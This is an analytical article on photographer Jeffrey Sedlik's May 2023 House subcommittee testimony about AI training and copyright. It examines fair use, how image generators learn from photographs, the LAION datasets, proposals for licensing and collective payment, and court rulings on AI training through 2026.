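# Jeffrey Sedlik's May 2023 House testimony on AI and photographers' copyright

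## The hearing, the witness and the law in dispute

Jeffrey Sedlik is a photographer and the president of the PLUS Coalition, a non-profit that develops ways of identifying images and their owners. On 17 May 2023 he testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or music on request. He asked Congress to require AI developers to get permission before copying creative works into their systems and to pay the creators. He also asked it to keep denying copyright to pictures that a machine makes from a user's text or image prompt.

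### The hearing

The Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, and the Internet handles copyright for the House Judiciary Committee. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired it, and Hank Johnson of Georgia was the ranking member, or senior Democrat. The session ran for about two and a half hours, and its official record is the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023). ChatGPT had been public for six months, and Issa read an opening statement he described as a hybrid of GPT and his staff.

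The day before the hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had briefed House members and testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Courthouse News' *'Human alchemy'* reported that he told Senator Marsha Blackburn during his testimony, "We think creators deserve control over how their creations are used." Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina later quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI was working on models under which people would get paid when a system used their content or style, and she hoped he would follow through.

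Issa said that generative AI could reach its potential only with "massive amounts of data, far more than is available outside of Copyright". He wanted a middle course between a restrictive approach he attributed to Spain and a permissive one he attributed to Japan. Johnson said he was hard pressed to understand how a commercial system built almost entirely on other people's works "owes nothing, not even notice" to the owners of those works.

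Five witnesses testified under oath, each with five minutes for an opening statement. Sy Damle, a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins and a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, spoke first. Testifying in a personal capacity, he said that AI training would "generally fall within the established bounds of fair use", the defence at the centre of the dispute. (CQ Congressional Transcripts' *House Judiciary Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property and the Internet Holds Hearing* (2023) gives this wording; the official version has "their use" in place of "fair use", evidently a slip.) Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a visiting researcher at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, agreed with Damle about training but thought Congress might usefully legislate on what the systems produce.

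The other three witnesses earned their living from creative work. Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, asked for "consent, credit, and compensation". Dan Navarro, a songwriter, singer and voice actor, supported the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and argued for permission and freely negotiated licences. Sedlik spoke last and was the only visual artist.

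No AI company had a witness on the panel, so nobody there could tell the members first-hand what a commercial image generator had copied. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, answered questions from Issa in writing. Much of the testimony was legal argument or prediction, and speaking under oath does little to make either more reliable.

### Sedlik's standing and his interests

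Sedlik told the subcommittee that he had been a professional photographer and filmmaker for 37 years, was a professor at the Art Center College of Design, and had been president of American Photographic Artists, a trade association. The association published his written statement in *Jeff Sedlik Testifies at Congressional Hearing* (2023). In the statement, he said he had created and owned hundreds of thousands of copyrighted photographs, which he licenses for a living.

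That ownership gave him the clearest stake in the outcome. A rule requiring developers to license photographs would create new customers for his pictures, and he told Ross that he had offered his works for AI training for years. The PLUS Coalition also had an institutional stake. It was building a registry of visual works and, with the press-technology body IPTC, updating its standards for rights metadata, the information inside an image file that names its owner and terms of use. The registry and standards would matter more if developers had to find owners and ask their permission. His teaching post and past presidency gave him no comparable stake, although the presidency does mark him as an advocate for the trade.

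Sedlik told Congress that the American Society for Collective Rights Licensing could collect fees for creators. An undated ArtCenter biography lists him as a director of the society, a connection that did not come up at the hearing. If he already held that post in May 2023, he was recommending an organisation he helped to run.

He was also in the middle of a lawsuit about the use of a photograph as a reference. He sued the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg (Kat Von D) in 2021 over a tattoo she made partly by tracing his portrait of the jazz musician Miles Davis, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Copyright Win Affirmed in Miles Davis Tattoo Suit* (2026). A jury found no infringement in January 2024, and three appeal judges affirmed the verdict in January 2026, according to *Ninth Circuit Accepts En Banc Review in Sedlik Copyright Case* by Glaser Weil, the firm representing him.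 On 9 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, as Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026) reported. The larger panel has since heard argument.

The suit concerns a tattoo, but it overlaps with the testimony. Sedlik told Congress that artists customarily pay to use a photograph as a reference and that AI training is a use of the same kind. He was suing over a reference use that hadn't been paid for, so he had good reason to want lawmakers to accept the first claim. He knew first-hand how photographers license their work, and the suit doesn't make him unreliable on that subject. His legal conclusions call for more care because he stood to profit from them.

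### How an image generator learns from photographs

An image generator is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters by training the generator on pictures paired with captions. The pictures usually come from the web, where photographs often have descriptive text attached. Some public collections contain only web addresses and captions, so the developer's software downloads the picture from each address, which puts a copy on the developer's machines.

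Most of the well-known image generators of 2023 used a method called diffusion. In training, the software adds random visual noise, like the speckle on an untuned television, to a picture from the collection. The model then predicts what noise was added, using the noisy picture and its caption. The software measures the error, typically as the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across the collection, usually many times, and the parameters gradually come to capture how pictures with certain words in their captions tend to look. To make a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

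The finished model does not store the photographs as files, and it can run after the developer has deleted them. Callison-Burch relied on this when he told the subcommittee that what AI systems learn is closer to facts, patterns and statistical correlations than to memorisation. That description is generally fair, but a generator can sometimes produce a near-copy of a training picture, especially one that appears many times in the collection.

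Callison-Burch and Damle, the two witnesses friendliest to the developers, did not deny that the copying was vast or that much of the material was under copyright. Callison-Burch said that image generators train on hundreds of millions of images and that "much, or even most" of the data behind generative AI consists of copyrighted works gathered by automatically crawling the web. Damle spoke of "many billions of pieces of content" for AI models generally.

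Sedlik and the musicians called the copying "ingestion". Irwin objected to the word "training" because, in his view, people train athletes and animals but only equip machines. The choice of word is part of the argument, since "training" invites a comparison with a student, while "ingestion" draws attention to the copy fed into the system.

### The reproduction right and fair use

Copyright in a photograph arises automatically when the photographer takes it. Section 106 of the US Copyright Act gives the owner exclusive rights, including the rights to copy the work, adapt it, distribute it and display it publicly. Copying a photograph can infringe the first of these rights by itself, even if nobody else sees the copy. Sedlik's legal case rests on this point. Developers say that the pictures their systems generate are not substantially similar to the photographs used in training, and Sedlik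 answered that the copying had already happened.

The main limit on the right is fair use, which Section 107 of the Act sets out. A court deciding whether a use is fair must consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask whether the copier used the work for something new or merely as a substitute for the original. Developers point to the extraction of general patterns, and owners to a commercial product that makes pictures.
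2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones, which favours a photographer who, like Sedlik, plans and controls every aspect of a picture.
3. The amount taken, in relation to the whole work. Training normally takes the whole photograph. Ross pointed out that even a small portion can be too much if it is the heart of the work.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work or on its value. Sedlik relied heavily on this one, arguing that a market in training licences already existed and that unlicensed copying usurped it.

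Courts weigh the factors together, so copying an entire work does not always rule out fair use. Damle cited the litigation over Google Books. Google had copied whole books but, by his account, won mainly because it let people search them and showed only snippets. He also noted that the Supreme Court had accepted home video recording in 1984 and, more recently, the reuse of software interfaces, while the file-sharing service Napster had lost. He took this history as proof that the doctrine can adapt to new technology. The outcomes also depended heavily on the facts of each case, which weakens any blanket claim that training is fair use or that it is infringement.

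Sedlik told the subcommittee that fair use "is not a right" but an affirmative defence, which the party who copied must raise and prove. He was correct about the burden of proof, but the distinction between a right and a defence matters less than it sounds, because Congress wrote into Section 107 that a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright". A developer who proves the defence has acted lawfully and owes the photographer nothing for the copy.

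### Inputs and outputs

In his opening remarks, Johnson usefully divided the subject into inputs and outputs. The input question is whether a developer may copy works for training without permission. The output question is whether anyone owns the resulting picture and whether it violates the rights of an earlier work's owner.

Damle and Sedlik disagreed less about training inputs than their rhetoric suggested. Ted Lieu of California asked Damle whether training a model on Taylor Swift's songs would require downloading them. Damle said yes, and that he regarded the downloading as fair use. He later told Kevin Kiley, also of California, that photocopying library books for research would infringe copyright if there were no fair use defence. Sedlik's opening statement called copying for AI ingestion "copyright infringement on a massive scale", without qualification. But he later told Zoe Lofgren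 that copying a work into a system would infringe "unless, fact-specifically, it's fair use". Both men therefore accepted that the question depended on fair use, but they predicted opposite outcomes. As Johnson noted, courts were still hearing the first cases in May 2023.

The test for outputs is different. A court compares the generated picture with the photograph and decides whether it takes protected expression. Copyright does not protect style alone, which is why Damle told Lieu that a new song in the style of Taylor Swift would not infringe her copyright. Callison-Burch wanted the law to focus on outputs. He said a teenager who learns to sing from Swift's records does nothing wrong by listening, and would infringe only by releasing an album too close to hers. This comparison leaves out the copying that Damle had just conceded. Unlike a teenager listening to records, a developer makes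 copies that need a legal defence.

Ownership of AI output is a separate issue. IPWatchdog's *Artists Tell House IP Subcommittee in AI Hearing* recounted that the Copyright Office had issued guidance in March 2023. Under that guidance, copyright protects only human authorship.

Answering one question does not settle the other. A model trained on unlawful copies might produce a picture that resembles none of them, while a fully licensed model might produce a near-duplicate of someone's photograph. In reply to Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania, Sedlik also said that a user can upload someone else's photograph as an image prompt. This case fits neither question neatly because the customer makes the new copy, after training is over.

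### The written and spoken statements

Sedlik's two statements make the same core case but differ in emphasis and sometimes in strength. In the written statement, as published by American Photographic Artists, he gives more history. He dates copyright in photographs to 1865, when President Lincoln authorised extending protection to them, and describes photographers as having embraced technology since the medium began. He also concedes, as he does not in his opening remarks, that a person who uses AI as a starting point for original expression should be able to get copyright in that expression.

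In his spoken testimony, Sedlik added his professorship and the work on metadata that would let artists state AI permissions and prohibitions in their image files. He also answered the developers' argument about dissimilar outputs and spoke of the "theft and exploitation" of visual works. Neither that argument nor the word "theft" appears in his written testimony.

Sedlik claimed less in his spoken statement than in his written one about how widespread the conduct was. He wrote that "most" AI developers build their businesses on unauthorised works, and he called generative AI as a whole "a technology founded on copyright infringement". At the hearing he said that "many" developers had done so and that "many generative AI platforms" were founded on infringement. The spoken version is easier to defend, because Sedlik could report what he had found in some data sets but could not survey the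 whole industry. He made his most specific request for new legislation, which is in neither statement, when Ben Cline of Virginia asked about digital watermarks and metadata. Sedlik proposed changing Section 1202, the part of copyright law that restricts removing ownership information from a work.

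## Photographs copied for AI training without a licence

Sedlik said that AI developers had harmed photographers by copying their photographs without permission, paying none of the licence fees that photographers live on, and building systems whose pictures competed with the photographers' own. He reported that he had looked for copied photographs himself and found them, but he had almost no figures for the money photographers had lost.

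Jerrold Nadler of New York, the senior Democrat on the full committee, cited reports that valued OpenAI at $29 billion and Stability AI at around $1 billion, then asked Sedlik what an average photographer earned. Sedlik said he had no statistics, but that many made as little as $20,000 to $40,000 a year. Even if that range is right, it doesn't measure how much income photographers had lost to AI. Sedlik didn't cite any lost commissions or cancelled licences, or say whether anyone had bought the AI training licences he offered. Stable Diffusion had been public for less than a year, so good data on lost income was unlikely to exist yet.

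Sedlik was less consistent about competition. His opening statement complained that unlicensed ingestion "forces human creators to compete with machine-made derivatives of their own original works". When Johnson asked how that felt, Sedlik replied that photographers expected technology to make great pictures easier to create. "That's not our concern here," he said, according to the House Judiciary Committee record, and he told Lofgren much the same. The two positions are compatible if he objected to supplying the raw material unpaid rather than to having a rival, but then competition is not really a separate harm. "Derivatives" is also an overstatement, since a picture that resembles no particular photograph is not a derivative work in the legal sense.

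### What a search of the open databases can show

Sedlik testified that he had found "thousands of unlicensed copies of my works" in open databases that AI systems use. In his written statement, as published by American Photographic Artists, he added that his peers had reported similar findings. He did not name a database, explain how he had searched or give an exact count, and no member asked him for these details.

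The best-known open databases of this kind came from LAION, a German non-profit. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) released 400 million pairs of images and captions in *LAION-400M*. The pairs came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (*T-MARS*, 2023). *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the general procedure for LAION's sets. The curators gathered image addresses and the descriptive text that web pages attach to images. Their software tried to download each picture, then dropped failed downloads, very short captions and extremely large or small images. An OpenAI model called CLIP then turned each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. The software measured how well each caption matched its picture by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and kept the pairs that scored above a threshold.

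LAION published a list of web addresses, captions and embeddings, but not the photographs themselves. It also published indices for searching the embeddings quickly. A photographer can therefore search the captions for a name, or submit a photograph and find the entries with the most similar embeddings.

A genuine match shows that LAION's software downloaded the picture from that address, because CLIP could not have produced an embedding otherwise. So even a database of links is evidence of at least one copy. A match does not show that a particular company later copied the picture, because web addresses stop working and developers filter the lists further. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, used selections from a larger successor, LAION-5B. Proof of what a company copied usually has to come from its own records. Callison-Burch told Ross that keeping careful records of training data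 was common practice in the industry, but Nadler complained that creators could see little of it.

If fifty websites carry one portrait, a search may return fifty matches, so "thousands of copies" could mean far fewer photographs. A similarity search also returns other people's pictures of the same sitter, which someone has to remove by eye. The word "unlicensed" is ambiguous too, because Sedlik licenses his work to all kinds of media and some of the matches may have been on paying customers' websites. Those customers' copies were lawful, even if nobody had licensed the copy that LAION or a developer then made.

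His claim is still plausible, since he owns hundreds of thousands of photographs and LAION's curators gathered a large share of the captioned pictures on the web. But nobody could check it from what he told Congress. EVOX Productions, a company that photographs cars, was more specific when it sued Stability AI and others in July 2026. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reported EVOX's allegation that the LAION sets used to train Stable Diffusion included about 104,000 of its photographs. The allegation is unproven, but the defendants can contest the specific source, model and number.

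### From copying to infringement

Sedlik and Damle both accepted that training copies need a fair use defence. Sedlik argued that the defence should fail because photographers already sell the permission that developers went without, so a developer that copies without paying takes a sale from an existing market. Illustrators and painters buy artist reference licences, which typically let them use a photograph as a visual reference for one or more new works. Stock photo agencies, he said, now "routinely" sell licences to AI platforms for ingestion.

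Reference licences exist. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to use her portrait of the musician Prince as an artist reference, and Andy Warhol based an illustration on it. Licences for AI training existed too. Sedlik named no agency, but Shutterstock had announced in October 2022 that OpenAI had licensed its pictures to train the image generator DALL-E.

The claim that the two kinds of licence belong to one market is less convincing. An illustrator pays for a particular photograph because of what it shows, while a developer wants hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and would not notice if any one were missing. A customer who uploads somebody's photograph as an image prompt is closer to an artist working from a reference. The agencies' sales to AI companies are better evidence because they cover the use in dispute.

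### Do models learn only facts?

Damle and Callison-Burch replied that training does not take anything a photographer owns. Copyright protects expression but not facts, and Damle told Lieu that a developer who extracts "unprotectable facts" from works and uses them to generate something new does not infringe. Callison-Burch told Lofgren that a generated work is not a collage of existing ones, because the system has distilled its material into a completely different form.

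Sedlik answered that images are data but "not merely unprotected facts", because a photograph is the photographer's depiction of a fact. The training method gives him some support, because the model's error score covers the whole noisy picture, including the photographer's lighting and framing, and the procedure does not separate those choices from the fact of what a guitar looks like. However, most of what the model retains is an average over a great many pictures, and nobody owns a general idea such as lighting a face from one side.

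The Copyright Office took a position closer to Sedlik's in its May 2025 report on AI training. It observed that developers train image models on attractive pictures so that the models will produce attractive pictures, and it rejected the argument that this use ignores expression. Sedlik had written two years earlier that developers used photographers' work for its "significant expressive value".

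Jon Baumgarten, a predecessor of Damle's who was general counsel of the Copyright Office from 1976 to 1979, also responded to him in a letter to Issa and Johnson five days after the hearing. Baumgarten (2023) called Damle's treatment of fair use "over-generalized, oversimplified and unduly conclusory" and compared it to the early debate over photocopying. People had argued then that copying articles was obviously fair, that nobody could get permission from thousands of scattered authors, and that copyright would put the country behind its competitors. Courts later ruled against some of the copiers, and photocopying continued, with licences that one organisation could sell for many publishers.

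The comparison is a good one, though Baumgarten picked cases that suit it. He disclosed that he had represented the publishers in them. He left out an earlier case, in which a federal court held in 1973 that government medical libraries could photocopy journal articles as fair use. The Supreme Court split evenly on the appeal, which left that result in place. Baumgarten was also slightly unfair to Damle. He quoted Damle telling Lieu that downloading Taylor Swift's songs for training "would be fair use", but Damle had begun the same exchange by saying that the answer depended on how the developer had trained the model.

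### Issa's portrait and the classroom

Issa kept his own questions until the end. He showed the witnesses a group portrait of Republican presidents by the painter Andy Thomas, who had worked from photographs, including some of Lincoln. Issa was confident that Thomas had not paid for most of them and asked whether that was fair use. Navarro said he would have tried to contact the photographers and pay them.

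Sedlik gave a more lawyerly answer. He said Thomas might not have infringed if he had drawn on several photographs of each man and been inspired by them, but might have if he had traced one on a light box, projected it onto the canvas or otherwise copied "the heart of the expression". This is a sensible account of the law on paintings, but it complicates his case on training, because he judged Thomas by the finished painting and AI developers by the copy they made at the start. That distinction is reasonable if Thomas only looked at the photographs, but less so if he first saved them to his computer, as a painter today might well do. If a painter can rely on several photographs without infringing, an artist who buys a reference licence may sometimes be paying for certainty rather than for a permission the law requires.

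Issa then said that a student's textbooks are paid for once, and after that the student owes nothing for what they taught. He asked whether computers learn in the same way. Damle called the analogy "very close", but said machines learn much less efficiently than people and need billions of works. Issa asked whether being "a bad student" meant the material shouldn't be paid for. Damle said that was a different question. Callison-Burch said his own students learn from the internet without paying, though he agreed that it was right to ask where the material came from and whether acquiring it was fair. Irwin said his parents had bought his sheet music, and broadcasters had paid royalties on the songs he heard on the radio.

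Sedlik gave his portrait of the blues guitarist B.B. King as an example. He said a teacher needs a licence to use the photograph to teach about King, but can rely on fair use to teach about Sedlik or the photograph itself. This is roughly right for textbook publishers but too strict for classrooms, because Section 110 of the Copyright Act lets teachers at non-profit schools display lawfully made copies in face-to-face lessons, and fair use expressly extends to teaching. The underlying distinction is still a good one, because someone who uses a photograph to show its subject shares its maker's purpose, while someone who comments on it does not. Training fits neither description well, because the developer extracts patterns from the picture along with millions of others.

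### The circularity objection

An old objection to the argument from lost licences is that it is circular. Anyone who makes fair use of a work avoids paying a fee that the owner might have liked to charge, so if the missing fee counted as market harm, the owner would have market harm in every case. The argument assumes that the owner was entitled to the fee, which is what the court has to decide.

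The federal appeals court in New York gave the standard answer in 1994 in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, one of Baumgarten's cases. Texaco's researchers had photocopied journal articles, and the court found that the use was not fair. It counted licence fees only from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and publishers by then had a working system for selling photocopying licences. On this approach, Sedlik's evidence about stock agencies is relevant and could be strong, because it shows buyers paying for the same use.

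Some AI companies may pay for licences to avoid litigation. For example, the music company Universal licensed its catalogue to the AI music company Udio in October 2025 as part of settling its copyright suit against Udio, according to Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*. Such a deal shows that a licence is practical, but it is weak evidence that the law required one.

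### How the argument has fared

The Supreme Court decided *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which concerned the same portrait of Prince that *Vanity Fair* had licensed in 1984, the day after the hearing. Warhol had made further pictures from the portrait, and his foundation licensed one to the publisher Condé Nast in 2016 for $10,000. Goldsmith received nothing. The justices held, seven to two, that the purpose of that use weighed against fair use, because both pictures served as portraits of Prince in magazines and the foundation had licensed its version commercially. The ruling is close to the distinction Sedlik had drawn with B.B. King, and it helped photographers generally. It settled less about AI training, since the court ruled on one licence and one fair use factor, and developers don't copy portraits to print them in magazines.

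In its May 2025 report, the Copyright Office backed the licence argument only where developers can obtain licences for training or are likely to be able to. Unlicensed copying should then count against them, but if licensing proves impossible, there is no market to harm. The Office concluded that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Office's report does not bind the courts.

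A month later, two federal judges in California took the opposite view on licences, both in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic agreed later that year to settle for $1.5 billion. Alsup assessed the training copies and the library copies separately, which supports Sedlik's point that each copy needs its own justification. But he held that authors had no right to a market in training licences.

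In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the same argument circular and rejected it. He found Meta's use of thirteen authors' books highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the originals, and said the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm. They lost because they had no evidence of such harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

The judges disagreed about competition. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching children to write well produces competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison misguided, because no child can produce competing works on the scale that AI can, and he suggested that copyright owners with good evidence of a flooded market would often win. Both judges rejected the argument Sedlik pressed hardest in his testimony. Chhabria found the market argument most promising, though Sedlik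 had disclaimed it to Johnson and Lofgren.

No court has yet made a comparable ruling on image generators in the leading American suits. In the case that artists brought against Stability AI, Midjourney and others in January 2023, the hearing on whether the judge can decide the case without a trial is set for 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). In August 2026, film studios including Disney were still opposing Midjourney's attempt to narrow their suit, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. A ruling may come sooner in EVOX's suit against Stability AI, which has a hearing on 11 January 2027. Stability AI has asked the court to dismiss that case on the ground that training was fair use as a matter of law, and also argues that EVOX sued too late.

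In the newest appellate ruling, on 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld a decision for Thomson Reuters against the developer ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to build a rival AI search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first US appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) treated the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that ROSS had aimed to compete directly, for a highly similar purpose. The trial judge had also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, a position Alsup and Chhabria rejected.

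The decision encouraged rights holders, including the Copyright Alliance's Kevin Madigan (2026), who wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), called it a disservice to fair use. ROSS's tool found existing court opinions and did not generate new works, so makers of image generators have an obvious argument that their case is different. A judge in New York also has the licence question before them in the combined suits against OpenAI, where the Copyright Alliance (2026) has filed a brief that cites *Texaco* and *Warhol* and argues that "robust" markets for training licences exist.

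### The Miles Davis tattoo

Sedlik's own lawsuit tests the custom of paying for references more directly. Von Drachenberg used his 1989 photograph of Davis as a reference and stencil without a licence, although Sedlik offers licences for it. The photograph shows Davis with a finger to his lips, and Sedlik directed the pose, lighting, hair, wardrobe and facial expression, according to HHR Art Law.

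The jury compared the works and found that the tattoo and the sketches for it were not substantially similar to the photograph. It also found that the artist's social media posts showing the photograph and the tattoo were fair use, as Miller Johnson's *Facts Not Feelings* (2026) recounts. She therefore owed Sedlik nothing, although she had traced a photograph that was available for licensing and custom would have required a fee.

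That verdict may be overturned. Courts in the western states use a two-part test of similarity. The first part is an objective comparison, which a judge can decide with help from experts. The second is whether an ordinary observer would find the works similar in "total concept and feel". IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026) notes that some judges think the test puts copyright owners at a disadvantage. At the argument on 29 September 2026, Sedlik's lawyers asked the larger panel to abolish the subjective part, as Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reported. The court has not yet ruled. A win would make it easier for photographers to challenge pictures that look like theirs, including AI-generated ones. It would help much less with his argument against training, because there the developer copies the whole photograph and similarity is rarely in doubt.

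## Permission, payment and the protection of image metadata

Sedlik asked Congress to require AI developers to get permission before copying a photograph and to pay for the copy. His written statement, published by American Photographic Artists, lists three ways to pay: directly to the artist, through the artist's agent, or through a collective scheme run by an organisation such as the American Society for Collective Rights Licensing (ASCRL). He suggested no price, penalty or statutory wording, and didn't say whether the new rule should override fair use. That last omission is a large gap, because a developer who can prove fair use doesn't need permission, so a rule that left fair use unchanged might change very little.

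### Permission before copying

Ross asked the three creators whether they would license their work to an AI company on reasonable terms. All of them said they would, though Navarro stressed that he would keep the right to refuse. Sedlik added that, because photographers get copyright automatically, permission for AI training "can't be an opt-out and shouldn't require an opt-in". The second half is puzzling, since "opt-in" normally means that developers must ask first. He seems to have meant that photographers shouldn't have to register or declare anything, and that developers should treat silence as a refusal.

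Dean asked whether anybody was building these models in a way that respected creators. Irwin knew of no one. Navarro compared the situation to the early days of sampling, when musicians routinely reused recordings without credit or payment, before licensing became normal. Sedlik was the most hopeful. He said some platforms were beginning to listen and adapt their systems, "or at least they are saying that this is in progress", but he named none. One possible example was Adobe, which had released a test version of its image generator Firefly two months earlier. The company said it had trained Firefly on its own stock library and on openly licensed and public-domain pictures.

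He also told Dean that there were two "gateways" to control, the data sets used for training and the prompts to which customers attach pictures. A developer could license every photograph in its data set and still receive an unlicensed one from a customer. Image recognition could flag an upload that matches a registered photograph, but it wouldn't show whether the customer had paid to use the photograph. An advertising agency, for instance, may well have bought the right to adapt the photograph it uploads.

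Stock agencies either own their pictures or license contributors' work under contract for a share of the revenue, as Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) explains. A photographer may have signed such a contract years before anyone wanted training data. In 2023, some Adobe Stock contributors complained that they had never knowingly agreed to their work being used to train Firefly. Shutterstock includes contributors in its data licensing unless they opt out. The developer in these deals has permission, but the photographer may have consented only by not opting out, an arrangement Sedlik told Ross was unacceptable.

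### How ASCRL collects and divides money

Sedlik has served as a director of ASCRL, a non-profit founded in 2015. By about 2021, it represented more than 16,000 illustrators and photographers, according to Venitsanopoulos in *Member spotlight*.

ASCRL's money comes from abroad. Many countries put levies on photocopiers and digital storage devices, or pay authors when libraries lend their work. A collecting society in each country gathers the money and sets some aside for foreign artists. Often nobody knows whose pictures people copied, so the society sends ASCRL a lump sum for American photographers and illustrators to share.

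American Photographic Artists' *What Photographers Should Know About ASCRL* (2019) describes how ASCRL divides the money. A photographer registers for free and authorises ASCRL to administer it. When a claims period opens, the photographer reports their published works. ASCRL awards points based on how many works are in publication and how often they appear, then divides the pool in proportion to those points, subject to any minimum and maximum payments it may set.

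This method is attractive for AI because it allows payment without tracing which photograph influenced which output. But the same article says that ASCRL "is not a licensing agency". In 2019 it had a strict policy against purely voluntary collective licensing, which might have competed with its members' own sales. Sedlik was therefore recommending an organisation experienced in dividing money that foreign laws require somebody to pay, not in selling permissions to American companies. To license AI training, it would have to change that policy and get new authority from its members. It would probably also need a different points formula, since publication figures don't show which pictures a developer copied.

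ASCRL has since taken an interest in collective licensing for generative AI. The Graphic Artists Guild advertised a talk on the subject by an ASCRL vice president, and the advertisement called the market "failed". Sedlik had told Congress that a market "clearly exists". Both descriptions can be true, because an agency can license millions of pictures at once, while a lone photographer has little that a developer would negotiate for. But the two arguments conflict in court, where lost licence fees count only if a market for the licences exists or is likely to develop.

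### Blanket licences, compulsory licences and opt-outs

Irwin went further than Sedlik and drafted a statute. *Statement of Ashley Irwin* (Irwin, 2023), his written testimony, proposes a new Section 123 of the Copyright Act that would make it an infringement to use "pre-existing human-created works" to equip an AI system without the creators' prior written permission. Creators could give that permission directly, through private licences or through collective licensing. The section would apply "notwithstanding any provision of this Act", so it would apparently override fair use.

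The draft needed work because it refers to human-created works rather than copyrighted ones. Read literally, it would require permission even for works in the public domain, such as Shakespeare's plays. It also gives the veto to the creator rather than the copyright owner, and in film music, Irwin's own field, these are often different people. His antitrust clause was more practical. Competitors who agree on a common price can break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and the clause would let copyright owners work together on collective licences for AI. Irwin also wanted AI companies to pay a percentage of what they earned from AI creations and related advertising, which would let the fund grow with the business.

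Navarro accepted blanket licences, which cover a whole catalogue in one deal, because he could still say no and withdraw. He rejected compulsory licences for AI, although his songs were already subject to them in music. He said that he benefits directly when another singer records his song under a compulsory licence, but that an AI system trained on it "supersedes" his work.

Lofgren had a compromise of this kind in mind. Thinking of the Music Modernization Act, she had brought creators and AI developers together some months earlier, but was disappointed by their progress. Perlmutter (2026), the Register of Copyrights, told the Senate that the Act grew out of a 2015 Copyright Office study and became law in 2018 after three years of discussions. The Act created a blanket licence for the songwriting rights in streamed music and set up the Mechanical Licensing Collective to run it.

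She asked Callison-Burch and Sedlik whether a similar agreement was possible for AI. Callison-Burch found it very difficult to imagine. Streaming services can count how often they play each song, but an image generator doesn't perform any of its training pictures. He had made the same point to Cline, saying nobody can work out how much of a system's output is due to Stephen King and how much to a random Reddit user. He did expect that companies might license images and songs voluntarily. Sedlik repeated his objection to unpaid copying and didn't address whether an agreement was practical. Music also has the advantage, as Irwin had told Nadler, that registered songs, recordings and artists have identifying numbers. Most photographs on the web have nothing comparable, and the PLUS registry is supposed to fill that gap.

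In his written testimony, *Understanding Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Relationship to Copyright*, Callison-Burch asked Congress to declare training on copyrighted works fair use and to let creators opt out. The Copyright Office could keep a registry of excluded works, and developers' software could check training data against it automatically. He mentioned two existing tools, the robots.txt file, which website owners can use to tell crawlers which parts of their sites to leave alone, and Have I Been Trained?, a site that let artists search image data sets and ask for exclusion from future training.

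Photographers have good reason to find this inadequate. Only a website's operator controls its robots.txt, and a professional's pictures are largely on other people's websites. Sedlik, who owns hundreds of thousands of photographs, would also have to list them all, and the developer could keep using any he missed. Removing a picture from the next data set also doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained. Callison-Burch acknowledged that problem when he asked whether it was "now too late" to honour the wishes of people in existing data sets.

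Damle objected to collective licensing itself, saying that it would "eliminate fair use in this area" by assuming that all training infringes, and that the billions of works involved far exceeded anything in similar American schemes. Baumgarten replied that negotiators could allow for fair use in the rates, the scope of the licence or its exceptions. Damle was right about the number of works, but his conclusion was less persuasive because a single contract with a stock agency can cover hundreds of millions of pictures. The harder problem is the enormous number of owners who have no agent, belong to no collecting society and may not know that their holiday photographs are in a data set.

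A voluntary licence can't cover those people. In 2026 the Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses copying for publishers, was inviting rights holders to join a collective licence for AI training, according to its *AISTL Overview Sheet* (2026). This is good evidence that such a licence is feasible for owners who join. A developer that crawled the open web would still have to account for everyone else's work, unless it trained only on licensed material. Callison-Burch warned that restricting developers to licensed material would favour large companies that already held licences and shut out start-ups.

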